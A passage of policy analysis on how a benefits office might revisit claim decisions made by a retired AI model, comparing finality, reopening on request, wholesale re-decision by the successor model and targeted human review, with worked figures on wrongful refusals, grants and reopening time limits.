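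The office could leave all the old decisions final. This takes no work, and Ruiz can spend the money without worrying that the next model will take it back. If every replacement reopened every claim, people could face a new decision every year or two. After a routine retirement, finality is the natural choice because nobody has found anything wrong. But this office now has a list of 100 people it wrongly refused, and ignoring them would be hard to defend.

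Reopening decisions on request lets officials spend their time on people who care about the result, and it keeps the time limits that claimants already know. But people have to suspect a mistake before they ask, and if a doctor's letter was overlooked, the refusal won't mention it. If one in five of the wrongly refused people came forward, 80 would still go without benefit, probably including many who were ill or had no adviser. The office could write to them, as transplant programmes had to write to kidney patients about corrected waiting times. Hardly anyone will ask the office to take their benefit away, so the 50 wrongful grants would stand.

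Re-deciding every case holds all applicants to the same standard, whether or not they complain. If the office adopted the successor's answers, it would correct all 150 errors. But 220 people would lose their benefit, and only 50 of them had received it wrongly. Another 60 would lose it through new mistakes, and 110, including Ruiz, because the successor decides close cases differently. The next model might reverse some of these results.

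Officials could re-decide the claims themselves. Nevada allows at most half an hour for checking a draft. At that rate, 10,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person. Reading only the 400 disputed files would take 200 hours, but officials would miss any errors that both models made.

If the old model had a known defect, the office can re-decide only the cases it affected. If the model never read past page fifty, for example, staff can find every longer file, tell those applicants what happened and have an official decide their claims again. The EU's rule on rating errors likewise makes notifying the people affected the first step. If the new model is merely better, officials can treat its disagreements with the old decisions as leads to check. They would have good reason to correct the 100 wrongful refusals and leave the 160 close cases alone. For the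 50 wrongful grants, the office would have to weigh the money it could recover against the hardship repayment would cause. Under Social Security's rules, it could reopen even plain errors of this kind only within four years, unless another ground such as fraud applied.

The office also has to act promptly. At 200 claims a week, the old model decided 10,000 claims in 50 weeks, so on the day of the switch all of them would still be within a 12-month limit like Social Security's. If the office waited six months to start its review, about 4,800 would have passed that limit, and the office could reopen those only for good cause or on one of the listed grounds.
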